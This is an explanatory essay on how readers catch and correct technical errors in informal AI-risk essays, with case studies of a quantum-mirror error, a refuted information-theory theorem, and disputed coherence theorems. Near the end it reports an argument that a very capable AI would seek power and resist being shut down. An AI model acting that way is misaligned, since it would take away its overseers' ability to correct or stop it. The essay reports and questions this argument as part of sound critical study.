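# How technical errors in informal AI risk essays are found and corrected

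## What these essays are and how an analogy can be wrong

Much of the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe first appeared in blog posts and on internet forums. These posts use facts from biology, limits from physics or theorems from mathematics to argue about how fast a machine might improve, or whether its makers could keep control of it. Their writers often have no training in the field they borrow from. An informal essay, as the term is used here, is an argument that its author publishes on a blog or forum without editorial peer review. If anyone catches a mistake, it is usually a reader, who points it out in a comment or reply after publication.

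Most of these essays, and most of the criticism of them, appear on three linked sites. The oldest is LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and started with a long series of daily posts, now known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI risk organisation, and AI risk has long been a regular topic on the forum. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good and who count AI among their main concerns. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective site for researchers who study how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. It officially opened in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

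### Why the argument went to forums

People discuss AI risk in informal essays mostly because essays are faster than papers. In an early LessWrong exchange titled *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, a critic complained that journals were slow, little read and hard to get at outside universities. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Yudkowsky's institute, defended writing papers but granted that almost all discussion of the subject took place elsewhere. He wrote that a three-hour conversation the day before had covered more ground than a twenty-page paper could, because nobody had yet written up the background that the participants shared. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) similarly argues that journals and conferences may once have been the best tools, but that a forum offers immediate publication, easy linking and a "distributed rating of quality" in place of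 peer review.

The pressure has grown since. In Transformer's December 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years in any other field. Most academics also long dismissed AI risk as fringe, so a writer on the subject could hardly count on a sympathetic referee.

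These writers gave up scrutiny before publication, and Transformer concludes that ideas in the field do not get enough of it. The same article reports that overworked computer science reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, so formal review is not an ideal alternative to a comment section. Muehlhauser's complaint was narrower but bears more directly on errors. He said that readers of a long blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson found five ways to interpret every other paragraph and no references to check anything against. Errors in such a passage are hard to prove because the critic must first establish what it claims, and the author can always reply that it meant something else.

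### What happens to a post

LessWrong accepts posts on almost any topic. Moderators decide whether each new post goes on the frontpage, where readers see it by default, or remains a personal blog post, which readers have to look for. A frontpage post should be relevant to the site's main interests, should not depend on recent events, and should try to explain rather than persuade. Accuracy is not one of the criteria, and a small team could hardly vet claims from every science. Apart from an annual review of older posts, the site relies on whoever reads a post to check its claims.

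How many people read an essay depends partly on votes. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, the votes add up to a score called karma, and posts with more karma stay visible for longer. Users can also cast strong votes, which count for more, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. In an example from the EA Forum's manual, one upvote, three strong upvotes worth two points each and one downvote give a score of six. *Revisiting the karma system*, a critical post on the same forum, argues that weighting votes this way lets a fairly small number of people decide which threads and comments everyone else sees, and so feeds groupthink. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts and already had a strong vote worth five points.

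Both sites also let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. On the EA Forum, the agreement vote does not affect a comment's position, so readers can upvote a criticism to make it more visible while they are still unsure that it is right. This suits technical criticism, because most voters cannot judge the calculation themselves. However, a reader of LessWrong's FAQ pointed out that early comments gather votes and stay on top while late ones go unnoticed, and someone who redoes a calculation properly will often comment late. Authors with enough karma can also delete comments under their own posts, though a public log records the deletions.

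Authors can edit a post after publication, and many posts exist in more than one copy. Everything on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, but an outsider's comment on LessWrong reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes it. In 2021, between 50 and 100 members could do this. When a post is copied between LessWrong and the EA Forum, the author's edits to the original carry over to the copy, but each copy has its own comment section, with a pointer to the other. LessWrong also sends about three chosen posts a week to a mailing list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. An essay can therefore reach many more readers than a comment that refutes it.

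### How an argument by analogy works

Many of the borrowings in these essays are analogies, and philosophers have worked out fairly carefully what makes an analogy good or bad. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The familiar case is called the source, and the case under discussion is called the target. An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between the two and concludes that the target probably, or possibly, shares some further feature of the source.

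The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, uses an argument that Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that all turn on an axis. He concluded that it is not unreasonable to think that they too have inhabitants. In 1966 Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed writing such arguments as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show the similarities and differences between the two cases, and each column shows how the features of one case are related, in particular whether one of them causes another. Reid's rows contain real similarities, such as that Mars and the Earth each have at least one moon, but his columns are weak because he gave no reason to think that a moon makes a planet habitable.

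Hesse set three requirements for an analogy. The source and target must share observable properties. The relations within the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kinds of causes operate in the target. The properties essential to the source must not be among the known differences between the two. In Hesse's view, the old comparison of heat with a fluid failed the third requirement once physicists learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

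Bartha thinks the requirements are roughly right but exclude too much. Mathematicians often argue by analogy without involving causes or observable properties. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning as well. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points. Bartha replaces the requirements with two conditions. The source must have a clear connection, whether causal, statistical or logical, between the known similarities and the feature in question. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

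A geometrical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. This suggests, by analogy, that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. We can judge the conjecture by looking at what a proof for rectangles uses, but not by listing what rectangles and boxes have in common. One proof uses the fact that when positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is greatest when they are equal. The perimeter fixes the sum of the two sides, *a* + *b*, and the area is their product, so the best rectangle has *a* = *b*. For a box with sides *x*, *y* and *z*, the surface area fixes the sum *xy* + *yz* + *zx*. The product of those three terms is (*xyz*)², the square of the volume, and it is greatest when the terms are equal, which makes *x* = *y* = *z*. The proof's key step therefore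 has a counterpart in three dimensions, and in this case the analogy can be turned into a proof.

Judging an analogy by counting similarities can be badly misleading. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some have taken as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the analogy supports life on ancient Mars better, because the extra similarity is the cold, which makes life harder to sustain. No general rule separates relevant similarities from irrelevant ones. The philosopher John Norton argues that whether an analogy holds always depends on particular facts about the systems in question, which would explain why a chemist or a biologist can sometimes immediately see an error that a clever generalist has missed.

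Another difficulty is that the target of an analogy in an AI risk essay is often a machine nobody has built, so the facts that would settle whether the analogy holds may not exist yet. Kenny Easwaran, in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book of the same name, remarks that people typically use analogies where they do not yet understand a domain well enough for stronger arguments. That is a fair reason to use them in these essays.

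### Four ways to go wrong

An essayist may be wrong about the thing they compare AI to. Suppose an essayist writes: "Cathedral windows are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows, and an AI's goals will drift in the same way." Window glass does not flow measurably over centuries; the panes were already uneven when the glassmakers finished them. A reader can check this by looking it up.

A derivation can be wrong even when its premises are right. Suppose an essayist writes that a program that doubles its speed every month will be twenty-four times as fast after a year. The essayist has multiplied two by twelve, but twelve doublings multiply the speed by 2¹², or 4,096. Anyone who redoes the calculation will notice the error.

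Errors in applying theorems are harder to notice, because the theorem itself is true and usually famous. For example, a writer might claim, "Turing proved that no method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so nobody can prove that this AI will shut down." Alan Turing proved that no single method gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove that a particular program stops, and they often do. To find the error, a reader has to compare the exact statement of the theorem with the sentence that cites it.

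Last, a true fact about the source may not carry over to the target. An essay might argue that a disease dies out once enough people have had the vaccine, so the world will be safe once enough AI companies are careful. The claim about vaccines is true for many diseases because each immune person breaks a chain of infection that would have reached others. A careful company does not stop a careless one from harming the public, so the same reasoning does not apply to AI companies. These errors are the hardest to prove, because both sides can agree on every fact about vaccines and still disagree about whether AI companies are similar in the relevant way.

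### Which errors matter

A claim is load-bearing if its failure would change the essay's conclusion. If the essay on drifting goals rests on experiments with real systems and mentions the windows only as an illustration, the mistake about glass is harmless, and the author can delete the sentence. If the windows are the only reason given, the conclusion has no support left. Correcting an error can even strengthen the author's argument. The correct figure of 4,096 is better support than the mistaken twenty-four for the claim that human overseers could not keep pace with the self-accelerating program. One can test whether a claim is load-bearing by removing it and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Authors under criticism have a motive to say that a claim was only an illustration, so the way the essay used the claim before anyone objected is better evidence than what the author says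 afterward.

How much a difference between the two cases weakens an analogy also depends on the strength of the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies meant to make a conclusion more probable from those meant only to show that it deserves investigation. A difference may undermine the claim that something will probably happen without undermining the claim that someone should look into it.

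Errors also need to be distinguished from disagreements of judgement. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument about the planets because people knew so little about what else might matter to life. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found it suggestive, since Reid claimed so little. They did not disagree about moons or orbits, so a table of planetary data would not have settled the matter. AI safety has many disputes like this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts in the field, found them split on many important questions, including some on which an outsider might expect consensus. A rough test for an error is whether the critic can name a fact, a calculation or the wording of a theorem that would oblige the author to concede. The critic can do this for the glass and the doublings, but it is less clear for the vaccines. Some of the longest disputes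 are about whether the disagreement is over an error or a judgement.

### From error to correction

Four things have to happen before a technical error stops misleading people. The first is detection, when someone states the error publicly and specifically. Calling an essay "bad physics" does not count, because nobody can check it. The second is acknowledgement, when the author publicly agrees that the criticism is right, in whole or in part. Some authors instead offer a reinterpretation, saying that the disputed sentence meant something else that is true. The third is correction, a change to the text or the argument that removes the error. Fourth, readers have to learn of the correction, including those who read the essay in its first week and never went back.

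The process can stop at any of these points. An author may admit a mistake in a comment but leave the essay unchanged, or correct the sentence without saying so while other people keep using the old version in their arguments.

The public record of such cases is a selected sample. It omits errors that nobody noticed, that a friend caught in a draft, or that a physicist spotted but never wrote down. Famous essays are over-represented because they attract more critics, and so are long quarrels, because people remember them. Documented cases can therefore show how detection and correction work and where they fail, but not what share of errors readers catch. Estimating that share would require specialists to check every essay in a random sample.

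## Recomputing a derivation and searching for counterexamples

A reader who doubts a calculation can redo it or look for a case in which its result is false. Redoing it can miss an error, because a wrong rule can give the right answer in the author's own example. This happened with a calculation involving a mirror in one of LessWrong's best-known introductions to physics, and the more serious half of the error got little attention for fifteen years. In 2025, two critics refuted a theorem from alignment research about seven weeks after its publication by testing it on their own cases.

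### A mirror with the wrong factor

Yudkowsky's *Configurations and Amplitude* (2008) is an early lesson in the Sequences' series on quantum physics. It is part of the background reading for people who discuss AI risk on these forums, though it makes no argument about AI.

In quantum mechanics, every possible arrangement of particles has an amplitude, which is a complex number of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The chance of finding the particles in that arrangement depends on the amplitude's squared length, *a*² + *b*². Unlike probabilities, two amplitudes can cancel when added.

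Yudkowsky demonstrates this with a single photon and two paths. The photon meets a half-silvered mirror, A, which transmits part of the light and reflects the rest at a right angle. The reflected light goes to an ordinary mirror, B, and the transmitted light to another, C. Both reflect it to a second half-silvered mirror, D, which has two detectors, E and F, behind it. In the real experiment, with paths of equal length, E never clicks, whereas each detector would click half the time if the photon were a little ball that went one way or the other at random.

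Yudkowsky calculates this by multiplying the amplitude by 1 when the photon goes straight and by *i* when it turns. With an ordinary half-silvered mirror, however, light that reflects off the front gets a factor of −1, and light that reflects off the back keeps its sign. A full mirror also gives −1. The table gives the photon's amplitude under both rules, starting from 1 and assuming that the front of D faces the light from C. The last column uses a third rule, −1 at every turn, discussed below.

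| Stage | *i* at every turn | −1 off a front only | −1 at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B (turned) | *i* | −1 | −1 |
| A to C (straight) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to D | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C to D | *i* | −1 | −1 |
| Total at E | −*i* + *i* = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Total at F | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Squared lengths, E to F | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 4 |

Yudkowsky's rule and the realistic one both predict that every photon ends up at F, so a reader who recomputed the experiment with the textbook factor would have got the same answer as Yudkowsky and might have stopped checking.

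### What the physicists said in 2012

In April 2012, a LessWrong member asked on the question-and-answer site Physics Stack Exchange, *What errors would one learn from Eliezer Yudkowsky's introduction to quantum physics?* One answer identified the factor of *i*. The asker reported this on LessWrong as a definite error, though apparently not a very consequential one.

Two commenters with doctorates in physics largely agreed. One explained that only the difference in phase (the direction in which an amplitude points) between the two paths matters, and that a workshop could build a mirror with the essay's exact phases, though nobody sells it as a standard half-silvered mirror. The other accepted the physics but disliked the series' advocacy of the many-worlds interpretation, on which every outcome of a quantum experiment happens in some branch of reality. They were right about the phase. Many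 textbooks explain this experiment with a symmetric beam splitter that multiplies the amplitude by *i* at each reflection.

Yudkowsky explained in a comment why he had left the text unchanged. He said he would have had to check the point with a physicist he trusted and perhaps draw new illustrations, for "an essentially trivial quibble" that didn't affect any larger point. He offered to accept a correction if someone else reworked the passage and got Scott Aaronson or another trusted physicist to verify it. Another reader pointed out that Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist. Yudkowsky added that real physicists had not objected to any of the mathematics, and that he was proud of this.

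The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a natural opportunity to make a correction when it prepared the Sequences as an ebook and asked readers for changes in *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook*. In one discussion of how to correct the description of the mirror, a commenter thought that the real mathematics would muddy the explanation and that the simplest fix would be to call the mirror custom-made.

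The essay still uses *i*, but it now has an editor's note. According to the note, a standard half-silvered mirror would multiply by −1 when the photon turns at a right angle, but the difference does not affect the substantive argument. The editors kept *i* so they would not have to specify which side of the mirror has the silver.

As worded, the rule in the note is worse than the one it corrects. If the photon picks up −1 at every turn, both detectors end up with the same squared length, as the last column of the table shows, and the cancellation that the essay is meant to demonstrate disappears. The editors evidently knew that the side matters, since they mention it at the end of the note, but they left it out of the rule. Working through the two-path experiment with the corrected rule would have revealed the error.

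### The factor nobody had asked about

In October 2023, titotal, a pseudonymous physicist with a doctorate in computational quantum chemistry, published a rewritten introduction to the same material, followed by a critique of the original. Titotal thought critics had spent most of their effort on a minor issue, the choice between *i* and −1. The serious mistake was that Yudkowsky's mirror does not weaken the light it splits.

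A real half-silvered mirror multiplies each outgoing amplitude by 1/√2, about 0.71. The two beams then have squared lengths of ½ each, which add up to 1, matching the one photon that went in. Under Yudkowsky's rule each beam has a squared length of 1, so the total probability is 2. The same problem appears in the bottom row of the table, where a photon that started with a squared length of 1 arrives with 4.

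Yudkowsky allows for this by treating only the ratios of squared lengths as meaningful. The ratios come out right only because of this experiment's layout, in which every route to E or F passes through exactly two half-silvered mirrors, so every final amplitude is too large by the same factor of 2.

Titotal therefore added a third detector in one of the two paths, between A and D. Half the photons should end there, and E and F should get a quarter each. But a photon that reaches the new detector has met one half-silvered mirror instead of two, so its amplitude is off by a different factor, and Yudkowsky's rule gives each detector a third of the photons. An actual experiment could show that the rule is wrong.

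Another of titotal's changes replaces one of the full mirrors with a half-silvered one, so that some of the light escapes. The correct figures are 25% of photons lost, 72.9% at one detector and 2.1% at the other. Titotal wrote that under Yudkowsky's rule half the photons would escape and half would reach a single detector, but this is a miscalculation. The light that recombines at D has an amplitude of 2, as in the original experiment, and the escaping light has an amplitude of 1, so the rule predicts a split of 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. Titotal's objection still holds, because 80% at one detector, 0% at the other and 20% lost is also wrong. The rewrite also mixes up its two detectors. Its step-by-step account sends two matching amplitudes to detector 1, but the next paragraph has them cancel there. The post criticizes someone else for careless mathematics, but neither of its own errors damages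 its argument.

The argument that followed was mostly about how much the missing factor matters. One defender of the original pointed out that a commenter had mentioned it more than ten years earlier and that at least one reader had noticed the problem and corrected for it. The defender added that Yudkowsky would surely have included the factor in any problem where it changed the answer. On this view, deciding what to leave out is a question of teaching, and a physicist has no special authority on that. Titotal replied that ten years without a fix made matters worse, and that for each reader who worked it out, dozens accepted the wrong rule or decided they were too stupid for the subject. Another commenter, who knew quantum mechanics, recommended the rewrite in a comment under the 2008 essay and admitted being somewhat embarrassed not to have noticed the error before titotal did.

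The essay's conclusion does not depend on the factor. Amplitudes cancel at E with or without it, and a photon that behaved like a ball could not produce that result. But the essay calls the rule universal, so readers may apply it elsewhere, where the factor does matter. Titotal is also right that the scaling matters for later questions about why squared amplitudes give probabilities. Still, the physicists in 2012 were answering a reasonable question about whether the series misleads, and most of its argument does not depend on this mirror.

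### A theorem about shared information

The second case is pure mathematics, from research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to settle on the same concepts. At the end of August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which proves a theorem about information that two sources share.

Suppose two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, both carry information about a third quantity, Λ, and that once you know either one, learning the other tells you almost nothing more about Λ. The information about Λ is then redundant, since you can get it from either source. You can replace Λ with a new quantity, Λ′, drawn using only X₂ and the probabilities that X₂ gave for Λ. By construction, X₁ adds nothing about Λ′ once you know X₂. Intuitively, X₂ should also add almost nothing about Λ′ once you know X₁, but Wentworth and Lorell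 called this surprisingly tricky to prove.

"Almost nothing" needs a measure, and they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a true distribution P and a model Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) measures how much worse, on average, Q predicts events that follow P than P itself does. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, D(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and D(Q‖P) about 0.37. In the theorem, P is the real joint distribution and Q is a version in which Λ depends on only one of the two sources. According to the theorem, if both original errors are at most ε, the error after resampling is at most 9ε.

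The proof has three steps. The first replaces Λ with a diluted copy that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise a constant. This shrinks every error in the theorem by the same factor, so if the inequality ever fails, it also fails for arbitrarily small errors, and it is enough to prove it for those. In the second step, the authors argue that when errors are that small, the KL divergence is approximately 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², which is twice the squared straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. The third step uses ordinary geometry to connect the two distributions in question by a path of three segments, each with a length bounded by the original errors. The distance between the distributions is therefore at most three times that bound, and squaring it gives the factor of 9.

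A reader commented that the first step felt like magic and made them suspicious, though everything else made sense. The reader was right to suspect that step but didn't say what was wrong with it, so the authors had nothing specific to answer.

### The false step

The approximation in the second step comes from expanding a logarithm:

ln(1 + t) = t − t²/2 + t³/3 − …, where t = (√Q − √P)/√P.

One can drop the cubic and higher-order terms if t is close to zero. The authors correctly showed that √Q − √P becomes arbitrarily small. But t has √P in its denominator, and the dilution in the first step also shrinks P, so t may not be close to zero.

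Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who found the error, explained it with two distributions over two outcomes. The first outcome has probability *zp* under P and *zq* under Q, where *z* is the dilution. With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.4 and no dilution, √Q − √P is 0.632 − 0.316, or 0.316. When *z* is one ten-thousandth, this difference and √P are both a hundred times smaller, so t = (√*q* − √*p*)/√*p* = 2 − 1 is still 1, even though the difference, now 0.00316, looks negligible. Q remains four times as large as P for this outcome however small *z* gets, so the cubic term, 1/3, never becomes negligible beside the quadratic term, 1/2.

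As *z* goes to zero, the true KL divergence in this example approaches 0.161*z*, while the approximation gives 0.2*z*, so the approximation remains about a quarter too high however small *z* gets. If Q is much smaller than P, the approximation is too low instead. With Q at a thousandth of P, the true divergence is about three times the approximation, and the ratio grows without limit as Q shrinks further. A bound proved for the straight-line distance therefore can't be relied on for the KL divergence.

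### Two teams and the same wrong explanation

Gillen and Harwood found this through numerical tests. They had already read the proof carefully for a project of the research group Dovetail and felt confident of every step. They wanted to prove a tighter bound than 9 and first ran the tests to see whether one was plausible. The tests produced distributions for which the error after resampling was more than ten times the larger of the original errors, which the theorem ruled out.

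One of them was convinced that the counterexample was a computer error and spent a full day looking for the bug. The suspicion was reasonable, because the distributions in the counterexample put nearly all the probability on one outcome and tiny amounts on the rest, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen significant digits. The two switched from numpy, a standard Python library for fast numerical work, to sympy, which manipulates formulas symbolically and can evaluate them to many more digits. The counterexample remained. They then went back to the proof, knowing that one of its steps had to be false, and found it.

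Wentworth and Lorell's own searches had also turned up similar violations, again with almost all the weight on one outcome, and they too had put these down to numerical error. Their post included a plot from an optimiser that searched for the worst case. By eye, the plot suggested a true limit of about 8, below the proved 9, and they attributed the remaining noise to occasional failures of the optimiser. The proof gave both teams a reason to distrust their numerical results, which were in fact correct.

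You can also see the theorem fail in an example small enough to work by hand. Two lights are each on about half the time, and they always agree except that, one time in a million, the first is off while the second is on. Λ is 1 if the first light is on and a coin toss lands heads, and 0 otherwise. If you predict Λ from the first light alone, the error is zero, because the second light adds no information. If you predict it from the second light alone, you go wrong only when the lights disagree, because you then give Λ = 0 a probability of one half when it is certain. The error in each such case is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the average error is 0.69 millionths.

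Now resample from the second light, so that the coin toss happens whenever the second light is on. Someone who watches only the first light and sees it off will put the chance of Λ′ = 1 at about one in a million. When the lights disagree, the chance is really one half, and the KL divergence charges ln(500,000), about 13.1, for each head. The average error comes to 6.7 millionths, which is 9.7 times the original and over the limit of 9. If the lights disagree once in a billion times, the ratio is 14.7, and it keeps growing as disagreements get rarer. (The theorem assumes that no combination of values is strictly impossible. Giving the impossible ones a tiny enough probability barely changes these figures.)

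Gillen and Harwood soon found a family of counterexamples whose ratio goes to infinity, so a larger constant would not have fixed the theorem. The authors changed the parameters in the critics' notebook and also found that they could violate the bound by any amount.

### Correction in public

When Gillen posted the counterexample in mid-October, one of the authors set the day aside to check it and began posting numbered updates in the comments. In the first, the author offered a partial defence, arguing that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, so the cubic term does go to zero and the flaw was not obviously fatal. The point about the cubic term is true but does not help, because the quadratic term goes to zero at the same rate. By the next update, the authors had gone through the code and the algebra, agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be near 1, and thanked the critics.

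In the third update, the authors put the chance that this was a fundamental and fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk of our theory" at over 80%. The theorem had been a step towards a larger result, roughly that if a somewhat random shared variable of this kind exists, then one fully determined by the observations exists too. The critics, Gillen and Harwood, were more hopeful and expected that the larger result could be saved. They reported that they had spent about a week searching for counterexamples to it, partly by hand, and had found none. The error of the determined variable had always stayed within a factor of two of the random one's.

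Several of the authors' early ideas failed within days, also in public. They proposed a different error measure, but when a reader asked whether it was trivial for the redundancy conditions, they agreed that it did not work there. They also conjectured that errors add up in a controlled way when a distribution is forced to fit several such conditions in turn. Lorell refuted the most general version numerically, but the version they needed held up, and they proved it for the redundancy conditions after some back and forth with a language model. In this result, both errors are measured from the original distribution, where the two lights' rare disagreements cause no problem.

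The numerical work also had problems. When the authors ran one of the critics' examples, they got a ratio of about 3.4, where the critics had reported more than 9.77, because the critics had divided by the largest of the original errors while the authors had divided by their sum. SymPy, which had settled the matter, also loses precision without warning in rare cases, and this had caused errors in a few of the critics' calculations. The algebra independently confirmed the counterexample here, but without that check a bug in the more trusted library could have misled everyone in turn.

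### The repaired theorem

On 31 October, about two weeks after the counterexample, Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. It opens by saying that Gillen and Harwood had shown the earlier theorem to be wrong, and credits them by name. The new theorem measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

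JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

Since M is always at least half of P and half of Q, neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, so a rare surprise can no longer add a penalty of 13.1. In the two-lights example, resampling raises the Jensen-Shannon error from 0.22 to 0.39 millionths, and the resampled error stays at about 1.8 times the original however rare the disagreements become.

The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The failed proof had relied on this property, which holds in ordinary geometry. If Λ has errors ε₁ and ε₂ on its two redundancy conditions, then after resampling one error is zero and the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both errors equal ε, this is 9ε, the original bound in a different unit. Lorell also proved a similar bound for a condition the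 first theorem had not covered, that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.

The new theorem does not restore the old one. Nearly all of the authors' earlier work measured error with the KL divergence, which has a clear meaning as the extra loss from predicting with the wrong model. Lorell wrote that the Jensen-Shannon divergence looks somewhat ad hoc by comparison, and was not sure whether to switch everything to it. One commenter thought that anyone who wishes the KL divergence were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another replied that it was a principled choice here, because minds should prefer models that predict efficiently. The correction therefore left open, as a matter of judgement, which kind of error a theory of shared concepts should measure.

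The new bounds held when Lorell tested them on three binary variables, using both random sampling and a search for counterexamples. Given how the first theorem failed, this is fairly weak evidence, because random sampling will hardly ever produce two lights that disagree once in a million times. The proof is better evidence because it is short and uses only standard properties of a known distance, with no approximation that has to hold in a limit.

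### Why one correction took weeks and the other years

Wentworth and Lorell's claim included a number, so a single distribution with a ratio of 10 was enough to refute it, with little room to argue that the theorem had meant something else. But Yudkowsky introduced the mirror rule with the words "roughly speaking", so people could always call a discrepancy a simplification, and for more than a decade people on both sides did.

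Gillen and Harwood also supplied code, so the authors could check the counterexample themselves. Within a few updates, the authors had changed the parameters and made the counterexample worse. Yudkowsky wanted a trusted physicist to vouch for the correction, which is reasonable for someone outside the field, but it meant that nothing would happen until somebody recruited one. Titotal's third detector lets readers see the error without a physicist, because anyone who knows that half the light takes each path can see that a third of the photons is the wrong answer.

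Gillen and Harwood's need for the theorem probably mattered most. They wanted to build on it, so they tested it on distributions that its authors had not chosen and kept going for a day after the obvious explanation. Few readers of Yudkowsky's quantum series needed to design an interferometer. Those who knew the subject had learned the correct rule elsewhere and had no reason to try his on a new arrangement of mirrors.

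The authors' incentives also differed. The theorem was essential to its authors' research, and they would have wasted months building on a false result if they had left it uncorrected. The mirror was only an illustration in an essay whose conclusion holds despite the error, and drawing new diagrams would have taken time from other things. An author who judges errors by their effect on the argument will leave such a mistake in place, even if thousands of people learn the rule from it.

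## Comparing a theorem with the claim it is cited for

Checking a theorem against the sentence that cites it usually takes less work than looking for a false step in a proof. But in the best-known case, an argument for AI risk circulated for more than a decade before a critic published a full comparison of the theorem with the claim.

### From a wasted penny to dangerous goals

An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) tries to explain why a very capable AI would behave like this. Suppose you prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. You have a mushroom slice and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. You then swap pineapple for onion and onion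 for mushroom, both for free. You now have a mushroom slice again and one penny less.

Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Your strategy was dominated, which means another available strategy (keeping the slice and the penny) does better in some respect you care about and no worse in any other. Yudkowsky presents the example as one of "a large family of coherence theorems" that connect self-defeating behaviour with departures from expected utility.

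Other writers turned this into an argument about AI. They claimed that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A sufficiently advanced AI, they reasoned, will not pursue dominated strategies, so it will be representable that way. They usually added that such an AI would probably look goal-directed, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down.

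The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the premise about theorems is false. Earlier critics had mostly attacked other steps of the argument. Thornley's appendix quotes fourteen papers, posts and discussions that assert the premise or something close to it, including a few by critics of the argument.

### What the theorems assume and prove

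Thornley went through the theorems that these sources cite. The table covers the most important ones.

| Result | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Known probabilities, and preferences that satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | Some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences that satisfy a longer list of axioms, again including completeness and transitivity | The same, with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences |
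| Dutch book arguments | An agent that accepts bets at odds matching its degrees of belief | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from the agent if and only if those beliefs break the rules of probability |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over results in each possible situation | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities |

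The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which the agent prefers. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else. None of these axioms involves trades or losses, and neither does Savage's theorem.

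Thornley describes Savage's theorem as an "if and only if", which is not quite right. One of Savage's axioms requires that the agent can divide the world into events as improbable as you like, so an agent that faces only a single coin toss can maximise expected utility and still violate this axiom. The error does not affect the objection, which depends only on Savage having assumed completeness.

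Dutch book arguments show how someone with inconsistent beliefs can be exploited. Yudkowsky's essay describes someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. A bookmaker can charge this person 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer loses 30 cents whatever happens. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to one, but it does not show that the buyer must be able to rank any two things they might want.

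The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise because it connects domination with expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. In his 2007 paper on self-improving AI, apparently the original source of the claim, Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses alone. According to Thornley, he overlooked completeness.

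In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money pump argument for each of the four axioms, but three of these arguments assume completeness. Money pump arguments also need assumptions about how an agent will behave from one trade to the next, and those assumptions may be false of an AI.

### The egg and the wedding album

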